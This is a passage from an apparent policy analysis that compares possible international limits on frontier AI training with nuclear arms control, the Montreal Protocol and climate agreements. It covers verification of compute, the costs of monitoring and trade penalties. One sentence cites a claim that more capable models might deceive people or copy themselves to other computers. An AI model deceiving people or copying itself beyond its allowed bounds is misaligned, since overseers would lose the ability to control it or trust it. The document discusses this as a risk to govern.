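The main argument against relying on substitutes is that governments also want a lead. We can add ordinary benefits to the RAND model, in which a head start is worth *h* and a race adds a danger *c*. Suppose accelerating brings medical and economic benefits worth 3 that a country would otherwise have to wait for, the head start is worth 2 and the danger is 4. Racing alone then beats joint restraint by 3 + 2 − 4, or 1, which gives a prisoner's dilemma. If narrow tools can supply benefits worth 2 of the 3 without accelerating, racing alone is worse than joint restraint by 1. The game becomes an assurance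 game, though each country must still be at least 75 per cent sure that the other will hold back. But if the head start is worth 5, racing alone gains 4 without the tools and still gains 2 with them. Even a perfect substitute for the ordinary benefits would leave a gain of 1, because a product that both countries can have gives neither a lead.

It may also be hard to separate the useful abilities from the dangerous ones. Grey and Segerie (2025) argue in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that the scaling that improves a model's coding might also enable it to deceive people or copy itself to other computers. Chemists knew that the chlorine in CFCs did the damage and could look for molecules with less of it, but AI researchers know of no comparable ingredient to remove. Some separation is possible with narrow systems, but only by giving up the generality that makes frontier models valuable.

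The history of CFCs suggests that today's lack of substitutes may not be permanent. Chemical companies abandoned promising research into substitutes when regulation looked unlikely, and AI companies likewise have little commercial reason to develop a safer design that does less. Bengio's organisation, LawZero, started in 2025 with about $30 million, a tiny sum in this industry. A credible limit on the most dangerous systems might draw far more money into alternatives, but governments that counted on this would be taking a bigger risk than they did at Montreal. Chemists in 1987 had a short list of candidate molecules and could test their toxicity in a laboratory, whereas there is no agreed test for whether a highly capable AI system is safe.

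### What AI restraint would cost

Company revenue gives a first idea of how much money is at stake. Anthropic's annualized revenue was more than $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to an unnamed source in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion* (2026). In August, The Business Times reported that OpenAI's was above $40 billion (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*, 2026).

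These companies earn their revenue from models they have already trained, and they could keep selling those models during a freeze on training. If the freeze also bound their competitors, they might make more profit for a while, because they would save the cost of training and no rival could overtake them. Their revenue is therefore closer to the cost of switching AI off than to the cost of not building more capable models.

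Investment is a better guide to the future. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026, 77 per cent more than the year before (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). Even after adjusting for inflation, that is more than ten times the EPA's estimate of what the whole CFC phase-out would cost the United States. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the $725 billion is planned spending, and the companies would save some of it under a freeze. They would lose the profit they hoped to make from it and much of the value of chips and buildings bought for larger training runs. Some of the spending also pays for running existing models and for ordinary cloud computing, which could continue.

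Neither figure includes what AI is worth to users beyond the price they pay, such as the benefit of having an illness caught early. The figures also leave out the harm that restraint might prevent and the losses to workers whose jobs AI takes over. For a government that mainly fears a rival, the largest omission is the value of a head start. Such a government might race even if AI companies were losing money, just as governments paid for missiles that earned no revenue.

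## Verifying warheads, chemicals, emissions and AI training

A government that gives something up under an agreement will want to know whether its rivals are doing the same. It can watch them from outside with satellites and other instruments, which diplomats call national technical means, or it can ask them to admit inspectors. Inspectors see more, but they may also see things unrelated to the agreement.

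Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this side effect is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons. In their account, monitoring must catch cheating often enough to make it unprofitable (transparency). It must also not reveal so much that the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting what it learns, through an attack or a military build-up, than by keeping the agreement (security). More intrusive inspections improve transparency but weaken security, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency-security trade-off.

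### When a deal needs no inspectors

In their model, one state may secretly try to build a new weapon while another watches from outside. Let *s* be the chance that the secret effort succeeds in a given period, *τ* the chance that the watcher detects an effort that has not yet succeeded, and *k* the cost of trying. *V* is what the two states save by having a deal instead of an arms race or a war. *G* is how much better off the cheat would be with the weapon than after getting caught. If both states care about the next period almost as much as the present one, a deal without inspections is possible when

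[*s* + (1 − *s*)*τ*] × *V* ≥ *sG* − *k*.

The left side is the most the watcher can take away as punishment, multiplied by the chance that it finds out about the cheating. The right side is what the cheat expects to gain. The watcher finds out if it detects the effort early or if the effort succeeds, because a state with a new weapon will show it off to gain leverage.

Suppose the deal saves 10, a successful secret programme is worth 100 more than getting caught, and each period of trying costs 1. The watcher needs at least a 37 per cent chance of detecting the programme if it has a 5 per cent chance of success per period, and at least an 89 per cent chance if it has a 10 per cent chance of success. A state with skilled nuclear engineers therefore needs closer watching than one without them. A ban on all nuclear weapons also needs closer watching than a limit of one hundred, because a few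 hidden weapons matter more when the rival has none.

If watching from outside is not enough, inspectors can raise *τ*. In the model, if inspectors learned only whether the other side was cheating, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat. But real inspectors also learn other things, which limits how much openness is safe for the inspected state. If deterring cheating requires more openness than that, the two sides cannot make a deal.

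A state that refuses inspection may be hiding something other than a violation, and Iraq in the 1990s is the starkest example. To be sure that Saddam Hussein had given up his banned weapons, inspectors needed access to his palaces and to the security service that had hidden the weapons programmes. That service also protected his life, at a time when the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors at these sites, and American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

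Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the shipyard. They reached no such agreement on armies or air forces. That agreement would have required inspections, which Britain resisted, partly because they would have shown how low its military stocks had fallen.

According to Coe and Vaynman, most Soviet-American agreements during the Cold War covered arms that each side could monitor by itself. A 1951 CIA report noted that freer inspections would leave the Soviet Union fewer chances to conceal weapons but would expose more American secrets. The superpowers agreed to inspections only in the few cases where they thought the risk to their own secrets was small.

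This evidence comes from case studies, and what officials said about the danger of inspections does not always show what they believed. Coe and Vaynman themselves report, in the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted at home, confident that Moscow would refuse. A government that did not want a treaty for other reasons could also have blamed the inspections.

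### Technologies with civilian uses

Monitoring is harder when a technology has both military and civilian uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) classifies technologies by two properties. The first is how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one, which determines how closely inspectors must look. The second is how widely armed forces and businesses use the technology, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors might learn.

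| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to a deal | Warships, tanks: states watch from outside or restrict where inspectors may go |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear plants: states accept intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

A technology with few uses is easier to inspect, as nuclear power shows. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. But the plant is separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so a government that admits inspectors reveals little about its tanks or aircraft.

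Satellites had no such advantage by the late 1970s. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a complete ban on anti-satellite weapons, and that the disclosures needed for closer monitoring could create an unacceptable risk.

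Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies and counted 29 cases, because some technologies changed category over time. In five cases, the technology was widely used and its military and civilian uses were hard to tell apart, which they call the "dead zone". Only one of the five led to an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, and it has no inspection system. The pattern is suggestive, but some categories contain very few cases, and Vaynman and Volpe classified the technologies already knowing how each negotiation had ended.

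They expect AI to fall into the dead zone. The difference between a military and a civilian system may lie deep in the code, and showing that code to a rival could expose the workings of many other products and weapons. This is a strong objection to a treaty on military uses of AI. An agreement to limit frontier training would avoid part of the problem, because it could cover every sufficiently large training run, whatever its purpose. Inspectors would still have to distinguish training from a data centre's other work, which might include serving banks, hospitals and armed forces.

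### Missiles and warheads

In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles, with inspections, and the Soviet Union refused. By the time of SALT I in 1972, satellites could reliably count silos and submarines but not the missiles themselves, so negotiators limited launchers instead. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe point to a change in the rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched satellites and aimed warheads with the same boosters, from similar pads, but by 1971 its military missiles sat in hardened silos and its space rockets looked different. Both changes made counting easier, and their effects are hard to separate. The Soviet Union had another reason to refuse in 1964, because a freeze would have locked in the American lead.

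The missiles covered by the INF Treaty were small and mobile, so satellites could lose track of them. American negotiators first asked for inspections "anytime, anywhere". Then officials in Washington considered what Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar under the same rules, and the CIA recommended no inspections at all.

Engineers found a way around the problem at a Soviet factory that had made the banned SS-20 missile and still made the permitted SS-25. The two missiles had identical first stages, but their second stages differed in size. At the factory gate, American inspectors used an X-ray device to measure the second stage inside its closed canister. This showed whether the missile was banned and revealed little else. Even so, Soviet officials later complained that the device's images were several centimetres larger than the treaty allowed.

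Soviet leaders also changed their minds about what they had to hide. In a 1986 Politburo discussion, the chief of the General Staff objected that inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were. The political leaders overruled him because they had concluded that inspections would embarrass the generals without endangering the country. This supports the theory only in part, because Mikhail Gorbachev wanted an agreement for economic reasons, and a leader who wants a treaty has a motive to judge its inspections harmless. The leaders' lower estimate of the danger may have been a result of their decision to make a deal as well as a cause of it.

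New START went further by counting warheads on deployed missiles. Each side told the other how many of these warheads it had at each base and accepted up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. Inspectors chose a missile, the host's crew opened its nose, and the inspectors counted the objects inside, which the crew had covered to hide their shape. Inspectors might therefore discover a false declaration about one base within months. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed.

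No treaty has counted the warheads in storage. A warhead fits in a small truck, and satellites cannot see into bunkers. Inspectors who enter a bunker also need to tell a real warhead from a dummy, but a measurement detailed enough to do this could reveal the warhead's design. The trade-off between transparency and security is therefore unusually severe for stored warheads.

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a solution in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*. Inspectors shine neutrons through an object onto a set of detectors, which the host has secretly preloaded with the reverse of the pattern a genuine warhead would produce. If the object is genuine, the two patterns cancel and every detector gives the same reading, so the inspectors learn that the object matches but nothing about its shape. To stop the host from loading a pattern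 that fits a dummy, the inspectors choose at random which detectors to use on the object and which to use on a warhead they already trust, perhaps one from a deployed missile.

Physicists have tested the idea with metal cubes. Even if it works with warheads, it can only authenticate what the host presents. To check that nothing is missing, inspectors would need reliable records of how much bomb material the country has ever made. When the United States published its plutonium accounts in 1996, 2.8 of the 111 tonnes it had made or acquired did not appear in its stocks or its records of use. That would be enough for 700 warheads at about 4 kilograms each, though officials attributed most of the gap to measurement errors and material left in pipes.

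### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Under the Montreal Protocol, each government reports how much of each chemical its companies produced, imported and exported, usually by September of the following year. The treaty's secretariat calculates consumption as production plus imports minus exports. It does not send inspectors to look for hidden factories. Governments reveal little except commercial figures, which the secretariat protects by publishing totals for groups of chemicals.

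If a government reports falsely or does not know about an illegal factory, scientists may still detect the production because the chemicals escape into the air. They have measured these chemicals for decades at stations around the world. The best test of this system was CFC-11, a chemical once used to make insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no production since 2010, so its concentration in the air should have been falling steadily.

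In May 2018, Montzka and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. Old foam still leaks CFC-11, but leaks alone could not easily explain the slowdown. They estimated that emissions in 2014 to 2016 were about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 per cent, higher than in 2002 to 2012. They could say only that the source was probably in eastern Asia.

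In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies had admitted using CFC-11 in foam because it was cheap. In May 2019, Rigby and colleagues published *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*. Using air samples from South Korea and Japan, they traced an increase of about 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This was at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. Nobody has located the rest, partly because large regions have no measuring station near enough.

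China began inspecting more than a thousand foam companies in 2018. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to roughly 52,000 tonnes, close to their level before the rise. It took more than five years to discover the cheating and about a year to stop most of it.

Air sampling avoids the trade-off that makes arms control difficult. Scientists discovered the problem with instruments in Hawaii, South Korea and Japan, so China did not have to open any factories to foreigners. The five-year delay was tolerable because the extra CFC-11 set back the ozone layer's recovery only slightly and no country gained a lasting advantage from cheap foam. Taking five years to detect a weapon that could decide a war would be far too slow.

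However, atmospheric measurements do not always get false reports corrected. China and India reported destroying nearly all their HFC-23, a waste gas from refrigerant factories, which should have cut global emissions by 87 per cent between 2014 and 2017. *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* (Stanley et al., 2020) found that emissions instead reached a record in 2018. The measurements revealed the discrepancy, but finding the factories responsible and getting them to comply required governments to cooperate.

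### Greenhouse gases

Countries estimate their greenhouse gas emissions and seldom measure them directly. They multiply the amount of an activity, such as tonnes of coal burned, by the amount of gas that each unit usually produces. This works well for carbon dioxide from fuel where energy statistics are good, but much less well for forests and for methane from farms and leaking pipes.

Honest errors in emissions data can be as large as the cuts governments promise. In 2015 revised Chinese statistics showed that the country had been burning up to 17 per cent more coal a year than it had reported. An outside observer could easily have mistaken this revision for evidence of cheating. That same year, Liu and colleagues found that Chinese coal contained less carbon than standard estimates assumed, which put China's 2013 emissions about 14 per cent below a widely used international estimate.

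Under the Paris Agreement, governments report their emissions at least every two years. The newest figures may be two years old, or three for some developing countries. Experts from other countries then check the methods and arithmetic. The agreement requires this review to be non-punitive and to respect national sovereignty, so reviewers cannot search for undeclared sources. A government can also stop reporting. The United States did not submit its usual annual inventory in April 2025.

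Satellites can check emissions independently, and they work better for methane than for carbon dioxide. A large methane leak stands out clearly, and a satellite can identify the gas field within days. But the United Nations Environment Programme reported in 2025 that companies and governments had responded to only about 12 per cent of its alerts, up from 1 per cent a year earlier. Carbon dioxide is harder to track, because a year of the world's emissions raises its concentration by less than 1 per cent and plants absorb and release far more over the seasons. Satellites can estimate the output of some large power stations, but they cannot yet measure a national total precisely enough to show whether a country missed its target by a few per cent.

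Reports under the Paris Agreement can therefore show whether a country's emissions are broadly rising or falling, but not how much of the change is due to the agreement or whether meeting the target required any effort. Some targets depend on economic growth or on a forecast of what emissions would otherwise have been, so a country can meet them while its emissions rise. The inspected country reveals little beyond energy and industrial statistics. Better verification is technically possible and would expose few secrets, but it would add little to an agreement with no penalty for missing a target.

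### What inspectors could count in AI training

AI training leaves no gas in the air to measure, and a finished model fits on a few disks, so most verification proposals focus on compute. Several of the works that Hatz reviewed compare advanced chips to the uranium and plutonium in nuclear weapons. Chips and these materials are hard to make and essential to the product, and inspectors can count them. But the comparison is imperfect because chips have many more harmless uses than plutonium.

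In Plan A, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2026, the United States and China would declare their compute during a pause. Inspectors would count the chips and audit the data centres, and companies could run training only at audited sites.

Electricity use provides a rough check on the declarations. Including cooling and other equipment, 100,000 chips of a type common in 2023 draw about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. A site that size needs large power lines and cooling equipment, which are visible to satellites. But a site with 10,000 chips draws only about 14 megawatts, much like an ordinary factory. A site's power use also does not show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

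Inspectors at a declared site would also need records of what the chips had done. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would keep a full record of the training run. Inspectors could later pick some chips at random, repeat short stretches of the recorded training, and check whether the results matched the fingerprints.

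Random checks can be efficient. Suppose a company has declared 100,000 chips and uses 2 per cent of them for a forbidden run. If inspectors examine 150 chips at random, they have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one that took part. This assumes that the fingerprints are genuine and that nobody can predict which chips the inspectors will choose. The method does not work for undeclared chips.

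For those, inspectors would have to depend on sales records, power data, intelligence and insiders. A smaller hidden site takes longer to train the same model, which gives inspectors more time to find it. A training run of 10²⁶ calculations, more than most estimates for the largest models of 2023, would take about a month on 100,000 of those chips and more than nine months on 10,000. Newer chips are several times faster, so the same run would now need fewer chips or less time.

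Two long studies from 2025 assess these methods. One of them, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, describes six approaches. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistle-blowers. The approaches are largely independent, so a cheater would have to defeat several at once. But Baker and colleagues add that many of the devices do not exist yet or have not faced a determined attempt to defeat them.

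Harack, Trager and colleagues are somewhat more optimistic. They conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology. The difficulty of verification depends on the agreement. For example, confirming that a known data centre has shut down is far easier than confirming that it is running permitted software.

Governments could make verification easier by accepting a broader ban. Coe and Vaynman note that the powers of the 1920s and 1930s could have limited mechanised armies without inspectors if they had also banned civilian motor vehicles, though the economic loss might have been too great. Closing every very large data centre would also be easy to verify, but it would shut down services that people already use, so governments would give up more by agreeing to it.

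If the data centres stay open, a company that admits inspectors risks exposing its models' design and training methods, which are worth billions of dollars. It may also reveal who its customers are, including its own government's armed forces. An inspected government would worry about sabotage too, since a rival that knew exactly where the chips were and how their power and cooling worked could disable them more easily.

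Engineers might ease this problem as they did with the INF scanner, by building a device that reports only whether a training run complied. Each side would have to trust the device, which may be harder than in 1987. An X-ray machine at a factory gate is simple enough for the other side's experts to take apart and understand. A modern chip has tens of billions of transistors, and its buyer cannot easily prove that the maker hid nothing in it. Hatz describes a study by Jeffrey Ding which found that countries needed more trust to share complex nuclear safety technology than simple kinds, because sharing it exposed more sensitive information.

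### How better algorithms weaken compute limits

Unlike a warhead limit, which means much the same after ten years, a compute limit becomes looser as researchers find ways to train equally good models with fewer calculations. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a wide uncertainty range of five to fourteen months. If it halves every eight months, a developer who stays within a fixed limit for two years can then train a model that would have needed eight times the limit at the start.

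Algorithmic progress may be slower for small, hidden projects. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that most of the gains came from changes that help large training runs much more than small ones. If so, a cheater with few chips would benefit less than average, while a company just under a generous limit would benefit more.

Governments could lower the limit each year to compensate. If the computing power needed for a given capability halves every eight months, they would have to cut the limit by seven eighths in two years. More companies and universities would then come under inspection, and inspectors would see more commercial and military secrets unrelated to frontier AI. Even then, the limit would not cover improvements that developers make after training. Research into better algorithms is even harder to monitor, since much of it takes place on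 small machines and in people's heads.

### Gan's clock

A verification system also has to detect cheating early enough for the other side to respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that agree to pause frontier development for 36 months. The follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Both keep adding chips during the pause, doubling installed compute every six months. The later the follower starts cheating, the more chips it has and the less time it needs to catch up, even though the visible gap between the countries has not changed.

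The example is a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of T = 3.2, R = 2.5, P = 1 and S = 0.6. A country that cheats receives T if it is not caught in time, but if it is, it ends up in a race and receives P. To make cheating unprofitable, inspectors need at least a 32 per cent chance of catching it before the follower draws level. The less time the follower needs to draw level, the faster inspectors have to work, which costs more. Neither country will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring, because that is all it gains from joint restraint over a race.

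| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, for each country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, and after that the countries would no longer agree to continue. If monitoring costs half as much, they can continue through month 31.8. The example ends there because a country that started cheating then could not catch up before the pause expired, not because cooperation breaks down. If monitoring costs twice as much, the pause never starts.

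The dates are illustrative, because Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring without evidence of what real governments would accept, and took the speed of AI progress from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Modest changes to the assumptions change the result a lot. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme after discovering cheating, the date falls from 18.9 to 10.9. If the follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months, and the pause cannot start at the original monitoring cost.

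A 32 per cent chance of detection is also less protection than most governments would want. It makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheated would succeed about two times in three. To cut that chance to 10 per cent, inspectors would have to make discoveries six times as fast. In the example, this would lower each country's payoff by more than 5 from the first day, over three times what it gains from the pause.

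The model includes only the money and effort that monitoring takes. Gan acknowledges that it leaves out the security risk of transparency, which is the main obstacle in Coe and Vaynman's account. In their account, the inspectors' budget hardly matters. If neither government would tolerate inspections more intrusive than the example requires at month 12, the pause would end then, however cheap inspections became. Monitoring devices that reveal less could therefore extend a pause more than a larger inspection budget could.

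In Gan's analysis, the time the follower needs to catch up shrinks and the cost of monitoring rises only because compute keeps growing. Both trends would stop if the two countries also stopped installing new chips. But they would then have to verify a ban on new chips too, and give up the ordinary services those chips could have provided.

| | Missiles and warheads | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Greenhouse gases | AI training |
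|---|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors or governments count | Launchers and, under New START, deployed warheads; never stored warheads | Production, imports and exports | Estimated emissions from each sector | In proposals, chips, electricity and training runs |
| Who does the checking | The rival state, by satellite and inspection | The treaty's secretariat, from national reports; independent scientists, from air samples | Foreign experts, from national reports; satellite operators | Nobody yet; in proposals, rival states or an international body |
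| How cheating would show | New silos, or a missile that does not match its declaration | More gas in the air than reported production can explain | Gaps between reports and satellite or energy data | Unexplained chips or power use, false training records, whistle-blowers |
| How fast | Days to months for launchers; perhaps never for stored warheads | More than five years for CFC-11 | Days for a large methane leak; two years or more for national totals | Unknown; at most 7 to 12 months to be useful in Gan's main example |
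| What the inspected side gives away | Weapon designs, the layout of bases and the state of its forces | Commercial figures | Energy and industrial statistics | Model designs, training methods, customers' identities and the location of critical equipment |

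## Trade penalties and supply controls in climate, nuclear and AI policy

Inspectors can find out whether a country is keeping an agreement, but they cannot make a country join or comply. The Montreal Protocol gave countries a reason to join by threatening to cut off their trade in the controlled chemicals. Governments and scholars have since tried or proposed similar measures for carbon emissions, nuclear technology and AI chips.

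The threat of exclusion from trade works only if an agreement's members control most of the market, because otherwise outsiders can trade with each other. Exclusion must hurt an outsider more than joining would, but hurt members little enough that they would carry out the threat. The outsider must also be able to end its exclusion by accepting the agreement's limits. If it stays excluded whatever it does, exclusion may weaken it but gives it no reason to follow those limits.

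### Nordhaus's climate club

*Climate Clubs*, by the economist William Nordhaus (2015), contains the best-known proposal for using trade penalties in climate policy. Members would agree on a minimum carbon price, which each could impose through a tax or tradable permits, and would charge the same percentage tariff on everything they import from non-members. A tariff based instead on the carbon in each product would miss most emissions. The United States, for example, exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity, so such a tariff would hardly affect its coal-fired power stations.

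Nordhaus tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff in a model of 15 countries and regions based on the 2011 world economy. Each country or region joined the climate club only if it gained by joining, and none joined when there was no tariff.

| Carbon price per tonne of CO₂ | Cut in emissions if all join | Tariff needed |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | About 2 to 3% for full membership |
| $25 | 18% | About 2 to 3% for full membership |
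| $50 | 36% | About 5% for nearly all the possible gains |
| $100 | 72% | Even 10% does not bring in everyone |

The club fails at a target carbon price of $100 because the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the carbon price, while the loss from the tariff does not. At medium tariffs, so few countries joined that the world's average carbon price was lower with a $100 target than with a $50 one. Tariffs are therefore least effective at securing the deep cuts that would stop global warming, although cheaper clean technology since 2011 should have made those cuts easier to secure.

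In one of Nordhaus's examples, the carbon price is $25, the tariff is 4 per cent and all the other rich countries have joined. The United States would be $8.2 billion a year better off outside the club if there were no tariff, but $44.1 billion a year better off inside with the tariff in place. Most of the change, $36.7 billion, comes from the tariffs that the United States could charge countries still outside, since a large buyer's tariff forces foreign sellers to lower their prices. The other $15.6 billion comes from escaping other members' tariffs. Without the $36.7 billion, the gain from joining would be only $7.4 billion, and retaliation could easily cost more than that.

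Nordhaus assumes that countries outside the climate club would not retaliate against its tariffs. In his proposal, governments would first amend international trade law to allow these tariffs and forbid retaliation. Barrett and Dannenberg object that a country refrains from imposing tariffs only because it expects others to refrain too, so nobody would believe a promise not to retaliate.

In October 2025, members of the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, were about to vote on a charge for ships' greenhouse gas emissions. American officials threatened countries that supported the charge with tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions, and the members voted to postpone the decision for a year. A large economy can use trade to block a climate agreement as well as to enforce one.

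Trade penalties also raise the question of who may decide what another country owes. Barrett argues that blunt penalties would lack legitimacy if the agreement behind them were unfair. He also warns that governments facing real penalties may weaken the treaty's targets to avoid being penalized. Nordhaus shares some of these concerns. He presents the club as an extended example instead of a treaty proposal, and says governments should adopt such a scheme only if its benefits justify the danger to the trading system.

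### When linking trade to climate fails

Barrett and Dannenberg argue that if outsiders can retaliate, a climate club is at best an assurance game, like the one the ozone trade ban created. It remains a prisoner's dilemma if a country would lose less from a trade war with every other country than it saves by free riding.

They tested this in an experiment with students in Germany, in groups of five. In each round, each student chose whether to contribute to a public good. Contributing earned 2 points for every member of the group, while refusing earned 5 points for that student alone. Students also earned points from trade, 3 for each trading partner in some groups and 1 in others. For the first five rounds, everyone in a group traded with everyone else. The groups then voted four times, with five rounds after each vote, on whether to link the two games so that contributors would trade only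 with each other, and so would those who refused.

Under the "unilateral" rule, one vote was enough to link the games, and every player could still refuse to contribute. Under the "multilateral" rule, linking needed three votes out of five when trade was worth a lot and four when it was worth little. These were the numbers at which the remaining players would gain by contributing. Those who voted for linking then had to contribute. Each row in the table covers 20 groups.

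| Rule | Value of each trading partner | Groups that linked after the first vote | Groups that linked after the last vote | Contributions in linked groups after the last vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | 3 | 80% | 80% | 94% |
| Multilateral | 3 | 50% | 95% | 99% |
| Unilateral | 1 | 100% | 75% | 72% |
| Multilateral | 1 | 40% | 75% | 100% |

A split group could lose on both trade and the public good. If three students contribute, two refuse and each trading partner is worth 3 points, linking the games cuts a contributor's earnings from 18 points to 12 and a refuser's from 23 to 14. In the groups with a unilateral rule and low gains from trade, linking raised average contributions from 46 to 58 per cent after the first vote, but average earnings fell from 11.3 to 10.8 points because students lost trading partners. After 15 of the 18 failures under the unilateral rule, the students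 either failed again or stopped linking the games.

The multilateral groups did better because nobody had to act until enough others were bound to act too. The Montreal Protocol similarly took effect only after enough countries had ratified it. But students who voted for the link were bound by it for five rounds, whereas a government that joined a climate club could quietly stop collecting the tariff. The experiment also assumed that players would always trade freely if they did not link the games. A failed climate club looks less costly when governments are already raising tariffs for other reasons.

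### The EU's carbon border charge

The European Union has introduced the kind of charge that Nordhaus thought would bring in few new members. Its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism covers imports of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. From October 2023 until the end of 2025, importers only had to report emissions. Since January 2026 they have owed money for the emissions from making these goods, which they will pay by buying certificates from February 2027. They can deduct any carbon price already paid in the country of origin.

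The charge is still small because the EU is phasing it in as it withdraws free emissions permits from its own factories. In 2026 a foreign producer that matches the EU's benchmark for its product pays for 2.5 per cent of its emissions. That share rises to 100 per cent in 2034. If the benchmark is 1.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel and the carbon price is €75, the charge per tonne of steel is less than €3 in 2026 and would be €105 in 2034. Producers that pollute more than the benchmark also pay in full for the excess.

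To calculate the carbon charge on an import, officials need to know how the foreign factory made it. The Montreal Protocol's negotiators also planned to ban goods made with CFCs but not containing them. Barrett writes that they dropped the idea because experts considered it infeasible. The EU simplifies the carbon calculation by covering only a few basic materials, but that leaves most of other countries' emissions uncovered.

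The clearest sign of the European charge's influence abroad is in Turkey, which sells about 40 per cent of its exports to the EU. In July 2025 its parliament passed a climate law that provides for a national carbon market, and ministers presented it partly as a response to the charge. If Turkey charges its own steelmakers for carbon, it keeps money that would otherwise go to Europe. China extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025, but it had planned to include these industries long before the EU adopted the charge. India has been setting up a carbon market while objecting to the European charge as unfair to developing countries. These governments all had other reasons to price carbon, so the EU's charge can explain only part of what they did.

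The EU's carbon charge on imports may also cut emissions less than it appears to. A country could send its cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, without reducing its total emissions. The EU uses less than a tenth of the world's steel, so exporters have plenty of other buyers. Russia has challenged the charge at the World Trade Organization, and in August 2025 the EU promised the United States that it would consider more flexible rules for American companies.

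The border charge also has no dedicated fund to help poorer countries switch, unlike the ozone treaty. In Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, Barrett recalls that other governments did little when India announced in 2015 that it would double its coal production. He thinks they should have offered to pay the extra cost of cleaner energy, with a penalty if India refused.

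### Civilian nuclear technology in return for restraint

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, combines an offer of this kind with restrictions on supply. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept international inspections. In return, they may share in civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

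According to the study by Boudreaux and colleagues that Hatz reviews, the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. The United States and the Soviet Union were also leading suppliers of reactors and fuel, so a country that one of them refused could not easily turn to the other. They used this leverage only on third countries.

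India's 1974 nuclear test exposed a weakness in the arrangement. India had not joined the treaty, and it used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members and sets common rules for nuclear sales. Since 1992 its members have generally required buyers that are not recognised nuclear-weapon states to open all their nuclear sites to inspectors, including those they built themselves.

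These controls blocked some routes to a bomb. In the 1970s the United States persuaded France to cancel sales of plutonium-extraction plants to South Korea and Pakistan. South Korea gave up its weapons programme, though it risked losing not only a supplier but also the American troops it relied on for its defence. Pakistan turned to uranium instead. The engineer A. Q. Khan had taken centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, and his network bought parts, many of them not on any control list, from European companies. He later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

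Joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not guarantee that a state would forgo nuclear weapons. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme as a member until its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Even so, nuclear weapons spread far less than many people had feared. In a preliminary draft of *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) note that about 40 countries can build them but only nine have. They think civilian nuclear help was important in persuading countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to do without weapons, though they accept that American and Soviet protection of allies also mattered. We can't tell from these numbers alone how much the treaty achieved, because many of the 40 may never have wanted a bomb. Some scholars think civilian help made weapons easier to build, and India's first test supports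 this view.

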